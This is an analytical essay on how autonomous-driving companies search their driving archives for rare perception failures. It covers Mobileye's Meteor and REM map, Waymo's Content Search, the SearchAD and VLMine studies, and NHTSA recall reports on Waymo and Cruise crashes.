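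"Red truck" is an easy query because red trucks are common and large, and most pictures that strongly match both words show one. "Cyclist carrying a ladder past a parked bus" is much harder. A picture of a cyclist next to a bus and a van with a ladder on its roof matches all the nouns, and such pictures are probably far more common than pictures of a cyclist carrying a ladder. A single image also can't show whether the bus is parked or has just stopped.

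CLIP is poor at connecting a descriptive word to the right object. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a test with the phrase "a green square" and a picture that contained a red square and a green circle but no green square. CLIP responded to both shapes. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), the image and text embeddings each encode which colour belongs to which object, but the two encodings aren't aligned. Correcting the alignment improved the matching considerably, so this weakness may be partly fixable.

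### Mobileye's 200 petabytes

In *Mobileye's Self-Driving Secret? 200PB of Data*, Mobileye (2022) described an archive of 200 petabytes, equivalent to 16 million one-minute clips from 25 years of driving. That is about 267,000 hours of video. Mobileye said its search could return thousands of results within seconds, even for rare conditions such as "tractor covered in snow" and "traffic light in low sun". The company uses the results to train its computer vision system.

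The release credits computer vision and language models but doesn't explain how they work together, so the search may differ from the method above. It also describes the search engine as holding "millions of images, video clips and scenarios", which could be the whole archive or a small part of it.

The speed is believable, but the number of results is weak evidence of quality. A similarity search gives every image a score, so it can return thousands of results even when no image matches the description. Mobileye didn't report the search's precision or coverage, or name any perception failure that a search had revealed or helped to fix. Someone may have searched for tractors because the software had missed one, or because a snowy tractor would illustrate a press release well.

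### A test with every image checked

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a public test, gives some idea of how well such searches work. It combines eleven driving data sets into a collection of 423,798 images. Annotators spent more than a minute on each image, over 7,000 hours in total, looking for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. Because they checked every image, the test can measure coverage as well as precision.

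The main measure is average precision. At each correct image in the ranked list, the software calculates the share of results so far that are correct. It then averages these shares, counting zero for any correct image missing from the list. If an archive has three correct images and they appear at positions 1, 4 and 30, the shares are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/30, and the average is 53 per cent.

The best of eight models scored 14.3 per cent, averaged over the 90 classes. On a related measure it scored 17.9 per cent, which means that if 100 images show an object, a reviewer who checks the top 100 results will typically find about 18 of them. Scores vary enormously between classes. This table gives the highest score any model reached, for written queries and for searches that start from five example pictures.

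| Class | Written query (%) | Example pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 74.8 | 42.0 |
| Tractor | 25.0 | 25.2 |
| Bicycle on the back of a car | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Wheelchair | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Bicycle on the roof of a car | 0.2 | 0.1 |

So "tractor covered in snow" combines one of the easiest classes with a moderately hard one. Karpathy's bicycles are harder, and searching for them with example pictures, which is closer to Tesla's first method, worked less well than searching with words. The scores also overstate how well the search works in practice, because an engineer has to choose a model before knowing which will work. The best model overall scored only 1.6 per cent on fog, while another scored 87.3 per cent.

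Large objects are much easier to find than small ones. One model scored 13.5 per cent on the largest third of the objects and 1.5 per cent on the smallest third. Other mistakes came from confusing related meanings. A search for cows returned traffic signs with a cow on them, and a search for fog returned pictures taken through a dirty windscreen.

These were general-purpose models, mostly tested as supplied. Embacher and colleagues raised one model's score from 9.1 to 12.1 per cent by training it on their own data, and a company with thousands of annotators could presumably raise it further. Mobileye's search may be much better than any of these models, but the company has published nothing to show this.

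### Waymo's Content Search

Waymo's *Seeing is Knowing* (2020) describes an earlier tool, Content Search, which covered 20 million miles of driving and billions of objects. To find people on scooters, engineers had previously searched for objects of a certain height moving at up to 20 miles an hour, which returned many other things. Content Search gave them three new methods:

- They can supply a picture, such as a photo or even a drawing of a cactus, and get back similar objects from the logs.
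- They can choose a very narrow category, such as a breed of dog or a model of car.
- They can search for words that appear in the scene, such as "oversized" on the back of a lorry.

The last method recognizes lettering, so a search for "school bus" would find a bus with those words painted on it. None of the three methods accepts a free-form description such as "cyclist carrying a ladder". That kind of search would require later tools, such as the Gemini searches used for Waymo's Spotlight category.

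Waymo's tool computes an embedding for each object instead of one for the whole image. This should help with small objects, since even a distant dog gets its own embedding. When Embacher and colleagues had one model process candidate regions of each picture separately, its score in example-picture searches rose from 8.0 to 12.5 per cent. As with Waymo's rarity scores, though, the tool can't find an object that the software never detected.

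Waymo says the tool contributed to better detection of school buses, scooter riders and animals crossing the street. It gives no accuracy figures for the searches and no error rates from before or after it used the tool.

### How Meteor turns a failure into a search

With all of these tools, someone has to decide what to look for. In May 2026 Mobileye announced Meteor, which is meant to make that decision automatically. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) calls it a "hypothesis-driven data mining engine".

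Training a neural network reduces its average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Suppose a fallen motorcyclist appears in one clip in a million, and the network's loss is 10 on such clips and 0.1 on ordinary driving. Those clips add only 0.00001 to the average, so training does little to correct the error.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), Mobileye's chief technology officer and chief executive, argue in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that more data helps only slowly with rare scenes. In their model, a rare scene with probability p appears about pT times in T training steps, and each appearance pushes the network in the right direction. Common scenes push it in random directions, and these pushes add up to about √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The total useful push is larger than the random one only when T exceeds about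 1/(dp²), so a scene that is ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data.

The random pushes arise because the common scenes in the model, which make up 90 per cent of the data, have two equally correct answers. This is reasonable for driving decisions, where a car can often either change lane or stay put, but less so for perception, where a stop sign normally has one correct label.

Meteor's aim is to compare whole scenarios instead of averaging over all driving:

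minimise over θ, maximise over s: average loss of θ on G(s)

Here θ is the network, s is a scenario described in words, and G(s) is a collection of varied examples of it. Meteor searches for the scenario with the highest average loss, and the network is then trained to reduce that loss. Averaging within a scenario prevents one mislabelled image from dominating the training.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the steps, using a network that misses partly hidden people:

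1. Meteor takes the network's failures on its training data and looks for a cause. In this case it suggests that the network relies on seeing a head, torso and legs together.
2. It writes search phrases that should find more such people, including "Torso visible, no legs" and "Feet hidden by car hood".
3. It searches the archive, re-ranks the results and selects the most informative ones.
4. It runs the network on the selected examples. If the loss is significantly higher than average, it accepts the hypothesis.
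5. The examples go into training.

A vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text, writes about 120 words on each clip in the archive and scores the clip for rarity, visibility and complexity. Meteor can search these descriptions and scores together with embeddings of clips, frames and single objects, for example to find night scenes with a rarity score above 6.

The second hypothesis on the launch page is that the network gives too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road. This weakness is plausible, but text search is worst at finding such objects. The embeddings of single objects may help find them.

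### What the acceptance test can prove

The test in step 4 compares the selected examples with average driving, which is mostly easy. For example, if the average loss is 0.10 and the loss on people with hidden legs is 0.30, Meteor accepts the hypothesis. But if the loss is 0.28 on people with fully visible legs in the same crowded car parks, the crowding explains nearly all of the difference. A better test would compare similar scenes with and without the suspected cause, but Mobileye doesn't mention one. Selecting the "most informative" examples before measuring the loss could also raise it, if "informative" means difficult.

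A wrong explanation might still lead to useful training data, since the network does badly in those car parks whatever the cause. A wrong explanation matters more for Genario, the simulator that Mobileye announced with Meteor. Genario takes a failure, its supposed cause and the conditions that trigger it, and generates realistic synthetic scenes. It can vary the obstacle's shape, size and position, the road, the light and the weather. This is useful when the archive contains few examples. But if the real problem is crowding and Meteor has wrongly attributed the failure to hidden legs, Genario could produce thousands of scenes of lone pedestrians with hidden legs. The network might learn to handle all of them and still fail in the car park.

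Mobileye says that Meteor works on "millions of hours" of driving data, that more than 8 million vehicles upload data daily, and that over 230 million vehicles worldwide have carried its technology. A vehicle that uploads data may send only compact map reports, with no video to search. None of these figures measures how well Meteor works. Mobileye has not reported how many hypotheses it tested, how many were right, or how much any error rate fell after training.

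### VLMine's rare words

*VLMine*, a paper by researchers at the robotaxi company Cruise and at Meta, reports results for a related method that doesn't require anyone to write a query. A vision-language model describes the unusual vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists in each frame, and a language model reduces the description to keywords. The software counts how often each keyword appears in the whole collection and scores a frame by its least common one. If "car" appears 50,000 times and "construction truck" 12 times, the software uses the count of 12 to score a frame that has both.

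The driving test used the Waymo Open Dataset. Its labelling budget was 3 per cent of the unlabelled pool, the same as in the main experiments by Jiang and colleagues. The baseline chose examples by how much five copies of a detector disagreed. The scores are the retrained detector's average precision, in per cent.

| Objects | Disagreement | VLMine | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All vehicles | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |
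| Vehicles of 8 m or more | 27.1 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| Vehicles of 10 m or more | 16.7 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| All pedestrians | 66.4 | 65.2 | 65.4 |
| Pedestrians up to 1.4 m tall | 15.2 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| Pedestrians up to 1.2 m tall | 10.4 | 9.6 | 11.6 |

The abstract claims improvements of between 10 and 50 per cent on three benchmarks, two of which are collections of ordinary photographs. These gains are relative, so a rise from 16.7 to 25.2 for the longest vehicles counts as 51 per cent, although the detector still does badly on them. The score for the shortest pedestrians fell by 8 per cent, so the claim doesn't hold for every group.

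The combined method did best on three of the four rare groups and almost tied for best on the fourth. It selects a frame unless another frame beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other, so a frame can qualify through a rare word or through disagreement. Combining the two methods works because they miss different things. Disagreement tends to favour large vehicles, while the keywords also pick up small dump trucks and detached trailers.

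The descriptions contain mistakes. The model described a yellow wall as a yellow truck, and in another scene it mentioned a badly parked van but left out a fire engine. It also tended to add dogs to busy streets that had none. The paper argues that these additions do little harm, because a word the model often adds by mistake becomes common and stops counting as rare. That is true, but if the model often added wheelchairs by mistake, a frame with a real wheelchair would look ordinary too.

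When engineers already know which objects a detector handles badly, searching for those objects can work better than searching for anything rare. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* compares the two approaches on another data set, with the same amount of training data each time. Random selection gave an average precision of 7.5 per cent for bicycles. Adding generally rare objects gave 7.8 per cent, and adding scenes chosen for bicycles and motorcycles gave 11.2 per cent.

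### Failures that nobody described

A written query can only find what somebody thought to describe. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a similar problem with tests of vision-language models, where people's biases limit which failures they discover. It proposes a program that asks a model questions and adapts later questions to the model's answers.

Some evidence suggests that automatically generated hypotheses can go beyond the guesses they start from. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model repeatedly tested a small vision-language model and kept a catalogue of its weaknesses, which the developers had started with their own guesses. The process eventually rewrote all of those guesses and found kinds of failure they hadn't covered, such as needless refusals and garbled arithmetic.

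Unlike garbled arithmetic, however, a missed object can be recognised only by comparison with something else. Meteor's first step uses failures on the training data, where labels provide the comparison. If an annotator has marked a stop sign behind leaves and the network misses it, Meteor could suggest foliage as the cause even if nobody had thought of it. This would be an advance on Tesla's search, which began with engineers who already knew about the problem. If the sign is also unlabelled, the network's output matches the labels and Meteor has no failure to explain.

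The cause must also be describable in words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario that their agent can name, and Mobileye deliberately leaves out "black swans", combinations of conditions too rare to train against. But a network could fail repeatedly because of a texture pattern that has no ordinary name. Searches using Meteor's phrases would then return scenes without the pattern, and the network's loss on those scenes would be about average, so Meteor would misclassify a real weakness as bad luck.

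Meteor would probably have missed Karpathy's bicycle on a car rack, because the network's output most likely matched its training labels, so the loss would have been low.

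## How a crowd-sourced map can expose a perception error at Mobileye

Mobileye could use its map to check a car's perception without relying on annotators. If earlier cars reported a stop sign at a junction and the next car passes without reporting one, that car's software may have missed it. REM, the system that builds the map, therefore collects evidence of perception errors as a by-product. Mobileye doesn't appear to have said publicly that it uses this evidence to find such errors.

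### From the camera to the map

Mobileye (2018) divides REM into harvesting, aggregation and localization.

In customers' cars, software on Mobileye's chip detects signs, lane markings, kerbs and crossings in the front camera's images, and the car records the path it takes. The car sends these findings in small packets called Road Segment Data. A patent application, *Crowd-sourced 3D points and point cloud alignment* (2022), describes packets that also include distinctive three-dimensional points and the camera's position for each image. Mobileye's *REM™ Gives Our Autonomous Vehicles the HD Maps They Need* (2021) explains that sending the images themselves would take too much bandwidth and raise privacy concerns. Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, described the data as "just information that a road sign exists" in The Algemeiner's *The Car's Camera Will Notify Authorities About Problems,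 Says Israel's Mobileye CEO* (2019).

Satellite positioning can be several metres out, so two cars that pass the same sign will place it at different points. Mobileye's servers line up the cars' reports using the landmarks they share, then combine the estimates of each landmark's position. If a single estimate is typically 2 metres out and the errors are independent, the average of 100 estimates is typically about 20 centimetres out. The servers also combine the paths that drivers took, which show where the lanes run on a road without lane markings.

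In localization, a car that has received the map works out its own position by matching the landmarks it detects with those on the map. The map can then give the car the location of a stop sign before the camera can see it. The map also contains information that is hard to get from one camera image. Mobileye's *The road to the future of mobility is being mapped by REM™* (2023) gives the example of which traffic light applies to which lane.

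According to Mobileye's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, REM collected data on 34.5 billion miles of driving that year from an estimated 8 million cars or more. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Mobileye, VW Gearing Up for 100,000 AVs by 2033* puts the total at over 32 billion miles, 20 per cent more than in 2024. The annual report's figures average about 4,300 miles per car, so many cars probably joined during the year or report only part of their driving.

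At 10 kilobytes per kilometre, 34.5 billion miles of reports would take up about 560 terabytes. Tesla's 2021 data set of one million ten-second clips took up nearly three times as much.

Mobileye (2026) said in its July announcement of a deal with the carmaker Stellantis that REM covers more than 95 per cent of public roads in the United States and Europe. That figure doesn't measure how often cars use each road. A busy junction may get thousands of reports a day while a country lane gets one a week, so a missing sign on the lane could take weeks to confirm.

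### What a missing report means

Suppose the map shows a stop sign at a junction and a car passes without reporting one. There are three possible explanations:

- The road has changed, because someone has removed the sign.
- The sign is still there and the car missed it.
- The map is wrong, perhaps because earlier cars mistook an advertisement for a stop sign or the servers placed the sign on the wrong street.

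Poor alignment can also make a detected sign look like a missing one. *How location reasoning helps AI agents make reliable real-world decisions*, by the mapping company HERE, points out that cars carry their sensors in different places, so one may place a stop sign five feet from its mapped position and another eight feet. If the server accepts only detections within six feet, the second car appears to have missed the mapped sign and found a new one.

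Leave aside errors in the map for a moment. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that someone has removed the sign since a car last reported it, and a 5 per cent chance that a car misses a sign that is there. A car never reports a sign that has gone. If the misses are independent, the probability of removal after n missing reports in a row is:

P(removed) = 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05ⁿ)

The second term in the denominator is the chance that the sign is still there and n cars missed it.

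| Missing reports in a row | Probability that the sign has gone |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 28.6% |
| 3 | 88.9% |
| 4 | 99.4% |

One missing report means very little for maintaining the map, but it is quite informative for finding perception errors, because there is a 98 per cent chance that the car missed a sign that is still there. If the next few cars report the sign, the first car almost certainly missed it, and no annotator has had to look at a picture.

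The cars in REM would miss far too many mapped signs for Mobileye to investigate each one. They cover about 95 million miles a day. If they pass one mapped sign per mile (a guess, for scale) and miss 5 per cent of them, the servers would receive nearly 5 million reports a day with a sign missing. Many of these will have an ordinary cause, such as a lorry that blocked the camera's view.

Looking for places where the misses cluster would be more useful. At a 5 per cent miss rate, 1,000 cars should miss a sign about 50 times, give or take 7, so a junction with 400 misses stands out. If most of those misses come from westbound cars in the early evening, low sun is a likely cause, and engineers could look for video of similar scenes. This only works if the servers keep a record of each miss after updating the map.

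The 0.1 per cent starting figure also depends on how recently a car confirmed the sign. Nexar, a company that collects dashcam data, reports that 2.5 per cent of traffic signs change in a year. At that rate, the chance that a sign has changed reaches 0.1 per cent after about two weeks. On a lane where the last car passed ten weeks ago, the chance is about 0.5 per cent, and a single missing report raises it to about 9 per cent. Not every change is a removal, so the true chances of removal are lower.

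### When every car misses the same sign

Suppose nobody has removed the sign, but a hedge grew over it in May and every car misses it. A server that treats the cars' reports as independent will still put the chance of removal at 89 per cent after three cars, as before, and the odds at about ten billion to one in favour of removal after ten. But the second car had the same hedge in front of it as the first, so its failure to see the sign added almost no information.

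A better calculation would include the hedge as a separate explanation. Suppose the chance that leaves have covered the sign since the last report is also 0.1 per cent. After three missing reports, removal and leaves each have a probability of 47 per cent, and the remaining 6 per cent is the chance that three cars missed a visible sign. After 100 missing reports, removal and leaves each have a probability of 50 per cent. More reports of this kind can't separate them, because every car would report nothing in either case.

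If leaves cover signs five times as often as people remove them, the probability that a sign has been removed is only 16 per cent after three missing reports. To choose the right figure, Mobileye would need to know how often foliage hides signs from its cameras. Tesla lacked the same number when it searched for hidden stop signs.

A wrong deletion matters because the map is also a safeguard. Mobileye says the map provides information about the road ahead even when an obstruction or poor visibility limits a car's sensors. For example, a car can stop at a stop sign hidden by a parked truck because the sign is on the map. Once the truck leaves, later cars will report the sign again, but a hedge may hide a sign for years. If the server deletes that sign, cars lose the backup at a junction where they need it. The map then matches what the cameras detect, so there is no further warning of the error.

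Mobileye hasn't published how many missing reports it takes to delete a sign, so it may well use a more careful rule than this one. Never deleting signs would not work either, because cars would keep braking for signs that were no longer there. In *ArgoTweak*, Wild (2025) calls blind trust in maps risky and argues that fleets need to verify and update them continually.

### Signs that never reach the map

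If the hedge covered the sign before the first car with REM drove past, the map may not contain the sign. When the next car misses it too, its detections match the map and produce no anomaly.

Mobileye's Form 10-K lists the combination of maps with live perception among its system's redundancies. It also claims a "quadratic" improvement from a design that fails only when two subsystems fail at once, so that two failure rates of one in 1,000 combine to one in a million. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent. Mobileye describes its new radar's failure modes as almost fully independent of the cameras', but that would be harder to say of a map built from reports by the same kind of camera and software.

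The map is still better than one car's view, because the reports come from different days, seasons and lanes. Suppose each car has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the overgrown sign, so that about ten out of 100 cars report it. If the server accepts those reports, the map contains a sign that most cars miss, and each later miss is evidence of a perception error.

If the server requires reports from at least half of the cars, it leaves the sign out. The ten cars that correctly reported it then appear to have made the perception error. *Negative Image for Sign Placement Detection* (Dannenbring, 2016), a patent application from HERE, describes building a profile of places where sign detection gives false positives. Such a profile could stop cars from reacting to a picture of a stop sign on a shop front. But if it included the overgrown junction by mistake, cars would ignore the real sign there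 even when they detected it.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

| Evidence | Someone removed the sign | Leaves cover the sign | The sign was never there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reports over time | They end suddenly | They decline over several weeks | There were never many |
| Image of the junction | No sign, or an empty post | A hedge, perhaps with some red showing | No sign, perhaps an advertisement |
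| Drivers' behaviour | Fewer drivers stop than before | Most drivers still stop | Few drivers ever stopped |
| Radar or lidar | No metal plate | Perhaps a metal plate behind the leaves | No plate at the mapped position |

The timing of the reports is the easiest evidence to get, because the servers already receive it. Timing wouldn't help much on a quiet lane, where a gradual decline in reports over ten cars can look the same as a sudden end.

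An image would often settle the matter, though one taken in summer might show only the hedge. Two Mobileye patent applications, *Active Image Sensing for a Navgational System* (Gdalyahu, 2021) and *Selective Retrieval of Navigational Information from a Host Vehicle* (Hanniel and Shapira, 2019), describe ways to fetch extra data from selected cars. Such a system could let a server request pictures of the junction from the next ten cars, which would take far less data than collecting video everywhere.

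Human drivers are useful because they know things that the camera doesn't detect. *Virtual Stop Line Mapping and Navigation* (Eshet and Braunstein, 2021), another Mobileye patent application, describes cars that report where they stop at a junction and whether another vehicle is in front. The server discards stops that are far from the others or made behind another car. It then places a stop line on the map, even if the road has no painted line.

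The same data could test whether the stop sign is still there. In the application, a car can recognise a junction from a crosswalk or from another vehicle crossing in front, so it could report its stop even if it missed the sign. Suppose 80 per cent of drivers stop when there is a sign and 20 per cent stop when there isn't. If eight of the next ten drivers stop, this is about 4,000 times as likely with the sign as without it.

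Drivers who know the junction may keep stopping out of habit after the sign is gone. If the sign is still there behind the hedge, drivers new to the junction may not see it either and may drive through. The server would also have to exclude any car that stopped automatically because of the map, since its stop would only reflect what was already on the map.

A second kind of sensor, such as radar, would help with some of these cases. Radar might detect a metal plate behind leaves, although it couldn't read the word on it. But REM gathers its data with the front camera, and the first carmaker to choose Mobileye's imaging radar for an automated driving system doesn't plan to use it until 2028.

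### What Mobileye has said it does with disagreements

In its 2021 account of REM, Mobileye says that software automatically compares each new report with the existing map and updates the map where it detects a change. This treats a disagreement between the report and the map as evidence that the road has changed. Academic work often does the same. Lambert and Hays's *Trust, but Verify* defines map change detection as determining when sensor data and the map no longer agree because of changes in the real world. In that task, a car's failure to detect a sign is a source of noise.

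Most of Mobileye's other material on REM is about helping the car drive, for example by keeping it in its lane on an unmarked road. On what appears to be its January 2026 earnings call, the company said that REM maps can also serve as the setting for simulations that train its planning software.

On its safety page, Mobileye says it validates perception offline with data from customers' driver-assistance functions, collected over billions of miles. Its examples are the detection of vehicles and pedestrians, which a map of fixed objects can't check. Mobileye also defines a perception error there as one that inevitably leads to a crash. By that definition, a missed stop sign wouldn't count if the map made the car stop anyway.

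In its announcement of Meteor, Mobileye doesn't mention REM or disagreements with the map as a way to find failures, though Meteor would be an obvious place to use such disagreements.

There appears to be no public account of Mobileye using a missing map report to find a perception error, although one of its many patents may contain one. Tesla has named disagreement between map and camera as one of its warning signals. Mobileye could be doing the same internally, since the comparison already exists and using it this way would take little extra work.

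Patent filings from outside Mobileye show what such a system might include. *High Definition Map Updates Based On Sensor Data Collected By Autonomous Vehicles* (Wheeler, Luo and Wu, 2018), an application from the mapping company DeepMap, describes a car that compares detected objects with mapped ones and records each match or mismatch. The server groups the records by location, removes outliers and updates the map. *Systems and methods for updating navigational maps* also checks whether the car itself caused the disagreement, by comparing the sensor with a second one. This check looks for poor calibration, though, so it would miss a well-calibrated camera whose software overlooks half-covered signs.

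The Mobileye patent closest to this idea is *Systems and Methods for Harvesting Images for Vehicle Navigation*, by Guberman, Fridman and colleagues. It describes a system that stores images in a map database by location and searches them again later with an object model that didn't exist when it stored them. If the new model found a stop sign in an old image from a junction where cars had reported none, that would show the earlier software had missed it. The abstract describes the second search but doesn't mention comparing its results with what the cars reported.

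## Failures that crashes and complaints revealed first

When a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, US law requires it to report the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. NHTSA publishes the manufacturer's report. Unlike the companies' talks, these reports usually give the date of a failure, some account of how the company learned of it, and the date when every car had the fix.

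The table covers five cases, four from Waymo and one from Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company. The last column shows the time from the first known event until the whole fleet had the new software.

| Case | First known event | How the company learned of it | Part at fault | Time to correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gates and chains (Waymo) | 4 December 2022 | Collisions, probably | Perception, planning or both | About two years |
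| Articulated bus (Cruise) | 23 March 2023 | A collision | Prediction | 2 days |
| Towed pickup (Waymo) | 11 December 2023 | Two collisions | Prediction | 32 days |
| Utility pole (Waymo) | 21 May 2024 | A collision | Perception and the map | 16 days |
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | 22 September 2025 | "Field monitoring" | Prediction and planning | 56 days |

### Two wrong predictions

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A Waymo car in that lane came up from behind and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

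Waymo (2024) blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles for its software's wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, but didn't say what the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would travel in line with its own body. At 20 miles an hour and an angle of 20 degrees, that would move the pickup about 3 metres sideways in one second, nearly the width of a lane. A car behind could then predict that the lane would clear, while the pickup actually continued straight ahead.

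If so, perception may have measured the pickup's position and angle accurately. Waymo called such combinations of vehicles "exceptionally rare". It may be right even though two of its cars met one within minutes of each other, because both met the same truck. They also ran the same software, so the second car was likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

Cruise's collision in San Francisco was with an articulated city bus, which has front and rear sections joined by a hinge. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The software still treated the hidden front section as moving forward and predicted that it would pull the rear section along, so the car braked too late.

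Cruise updated all 300 of its cars within two days and said that no other collision had the same cause. It filed the report 11 days after the crash, which is too soon to tell much about whether the failure would recur.

### A pole, and sixteen gates and chains

The utility pole is the clearest perception failure of the five. A Waymo car with no passengers was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that had to coincide:

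- the pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score";
- the pole was in the car's intended path;
- nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score. Presumably it estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that a car doesn't brake hard for a plastic bag. If so, the software detected the pole but misidentified it. Because the road edge was missing from the map, the car had no backup for that error, as could also happen if a stop sign were deleted from Mobileye's map.

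*The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a blog post, suggests that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It asks how a low damage score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the answer may be that the error usually had no effect. A car that gives a pole the wrong score but drives past it behaves normally, with no hard braking or odd steering to notice.

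If Waymo stores these scores, though, its engineers could have searched for the error directly by selecting every object that the auto-labeller called a pole and the car scored as harmless. Waymo doesn't say whether they had tried this. After the crash, it updated the software in all affected cars by 3 June and gave them a corrected map by 6 June.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions between Waymo vehicles and gates or chains. NHTSA had asked Waymo about seven that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, but doesn't say how many had each cause.

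Chains may be hard to detect. A chain 2 centimetres thick, hung across a driveway 20 metres ahead, spans only about 0.06 degrees vertically. If the lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, a level stretch of the chain could lie entirely between two of them. A gate made of thick bars is much easier to detect, so a collision with one is more likely to come from misjudging whether it was open or about to open.

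Waymo says its internal safety processes had identified collisions with such barriers as an area for improvement, and that software updates were in progress, before NHTSA began investigating in May 2024. This is believable, since NHTSA's *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), the notice that opened the investigation, relied partly on Waymo's own crash reports. But Waymo says it identified "collisions", so its cars had probably already hit some barriers. The final update reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024.

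In the filing, Waymo claims that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, so more could still happen. A crash report on Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* page describes one in Los Angeles in July 2025. A Waymo car stopped for a closed barrier arm at a car park, then moved forward and touched it at 2 miles an hour. The car had probably detected the arm, since it stopped first, so this may be a different fault.

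NHTSA closed its investigation the same month, citing the recalls for the pole and the gates, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* states that the agency had 367 reports by then, including 109 crashes, one of which involved an injury.

Two recalls from 2026 also show the difference between failing to detect a hazard and failing to respond to it correctly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that on faster roads its cars might detect a flooded lane that could be impassable and slow down without stopping, which is a planning failure. In the other recall, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's summary says that Waymo will update the software to detect when a car is in such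 a zone, so perception was probably at least part of that problem. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the correction.

The US regulator NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility from conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond properly. Tesla's warning signals are weak in these conditions because the same glare can hide an object from the network in every frame and dazzle a driver who might otherwise intervene.

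### Stopped school buses

Waymo's cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week, so images of them are easy to collect. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. A minute later, the signals may be off and the same bus may be ordinary slow traffic. The car therefore has to recognise both the bus and whether it is signalling drivers to stop, and stay stopped while it is.

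The timeline comes mainly from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025); NHTSA's opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025); and NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release dated 20 August |
| 22 September | A Waymo car slows to 5 miles an hour for a school bus, then passes it; this is the first event that Waymo links to the defect |
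| 22 September | A Waymo car drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the media report it |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation because of the Atlanta report |
| 29 October | The Austin school district, whose bus cameras have recorded 12 illegal passes, writes to Waymo |
| 30 October | Waymo's safety committee approves an urgent software fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix in all affected cars |
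| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a loading school bus in Austin after a remote worker gives a wrong answer |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The two events of 22 September may be the same incident, but the descriptions differ. In Atlanta the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove across the front of the bus, near children getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side.

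According to Waymo, its cars are designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then wrongly predicted that some cars stopped for a school bus were in the bus's way, and the cars drove on to clear the path. The planning software also gave clearing the path priority over staying stopped while the bus's lights flashed. The fix corrected that priority. By this account, perception worked, since the cars had stopped for the bus.

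That explanation may not cover every case. Waymo links 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers, reports 19 passes in Austin alone since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. At least seven of those either brought no citation or had some other cause. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. If any of those happened in May, the August release can't have caused them.

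The Austin letter also mentions five violations after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to reassure the district. Some of these cars may not yet have had the fix, which didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November. The unfinished rollout can't explain incidents after that date. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

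### Seven buses in a parking lot

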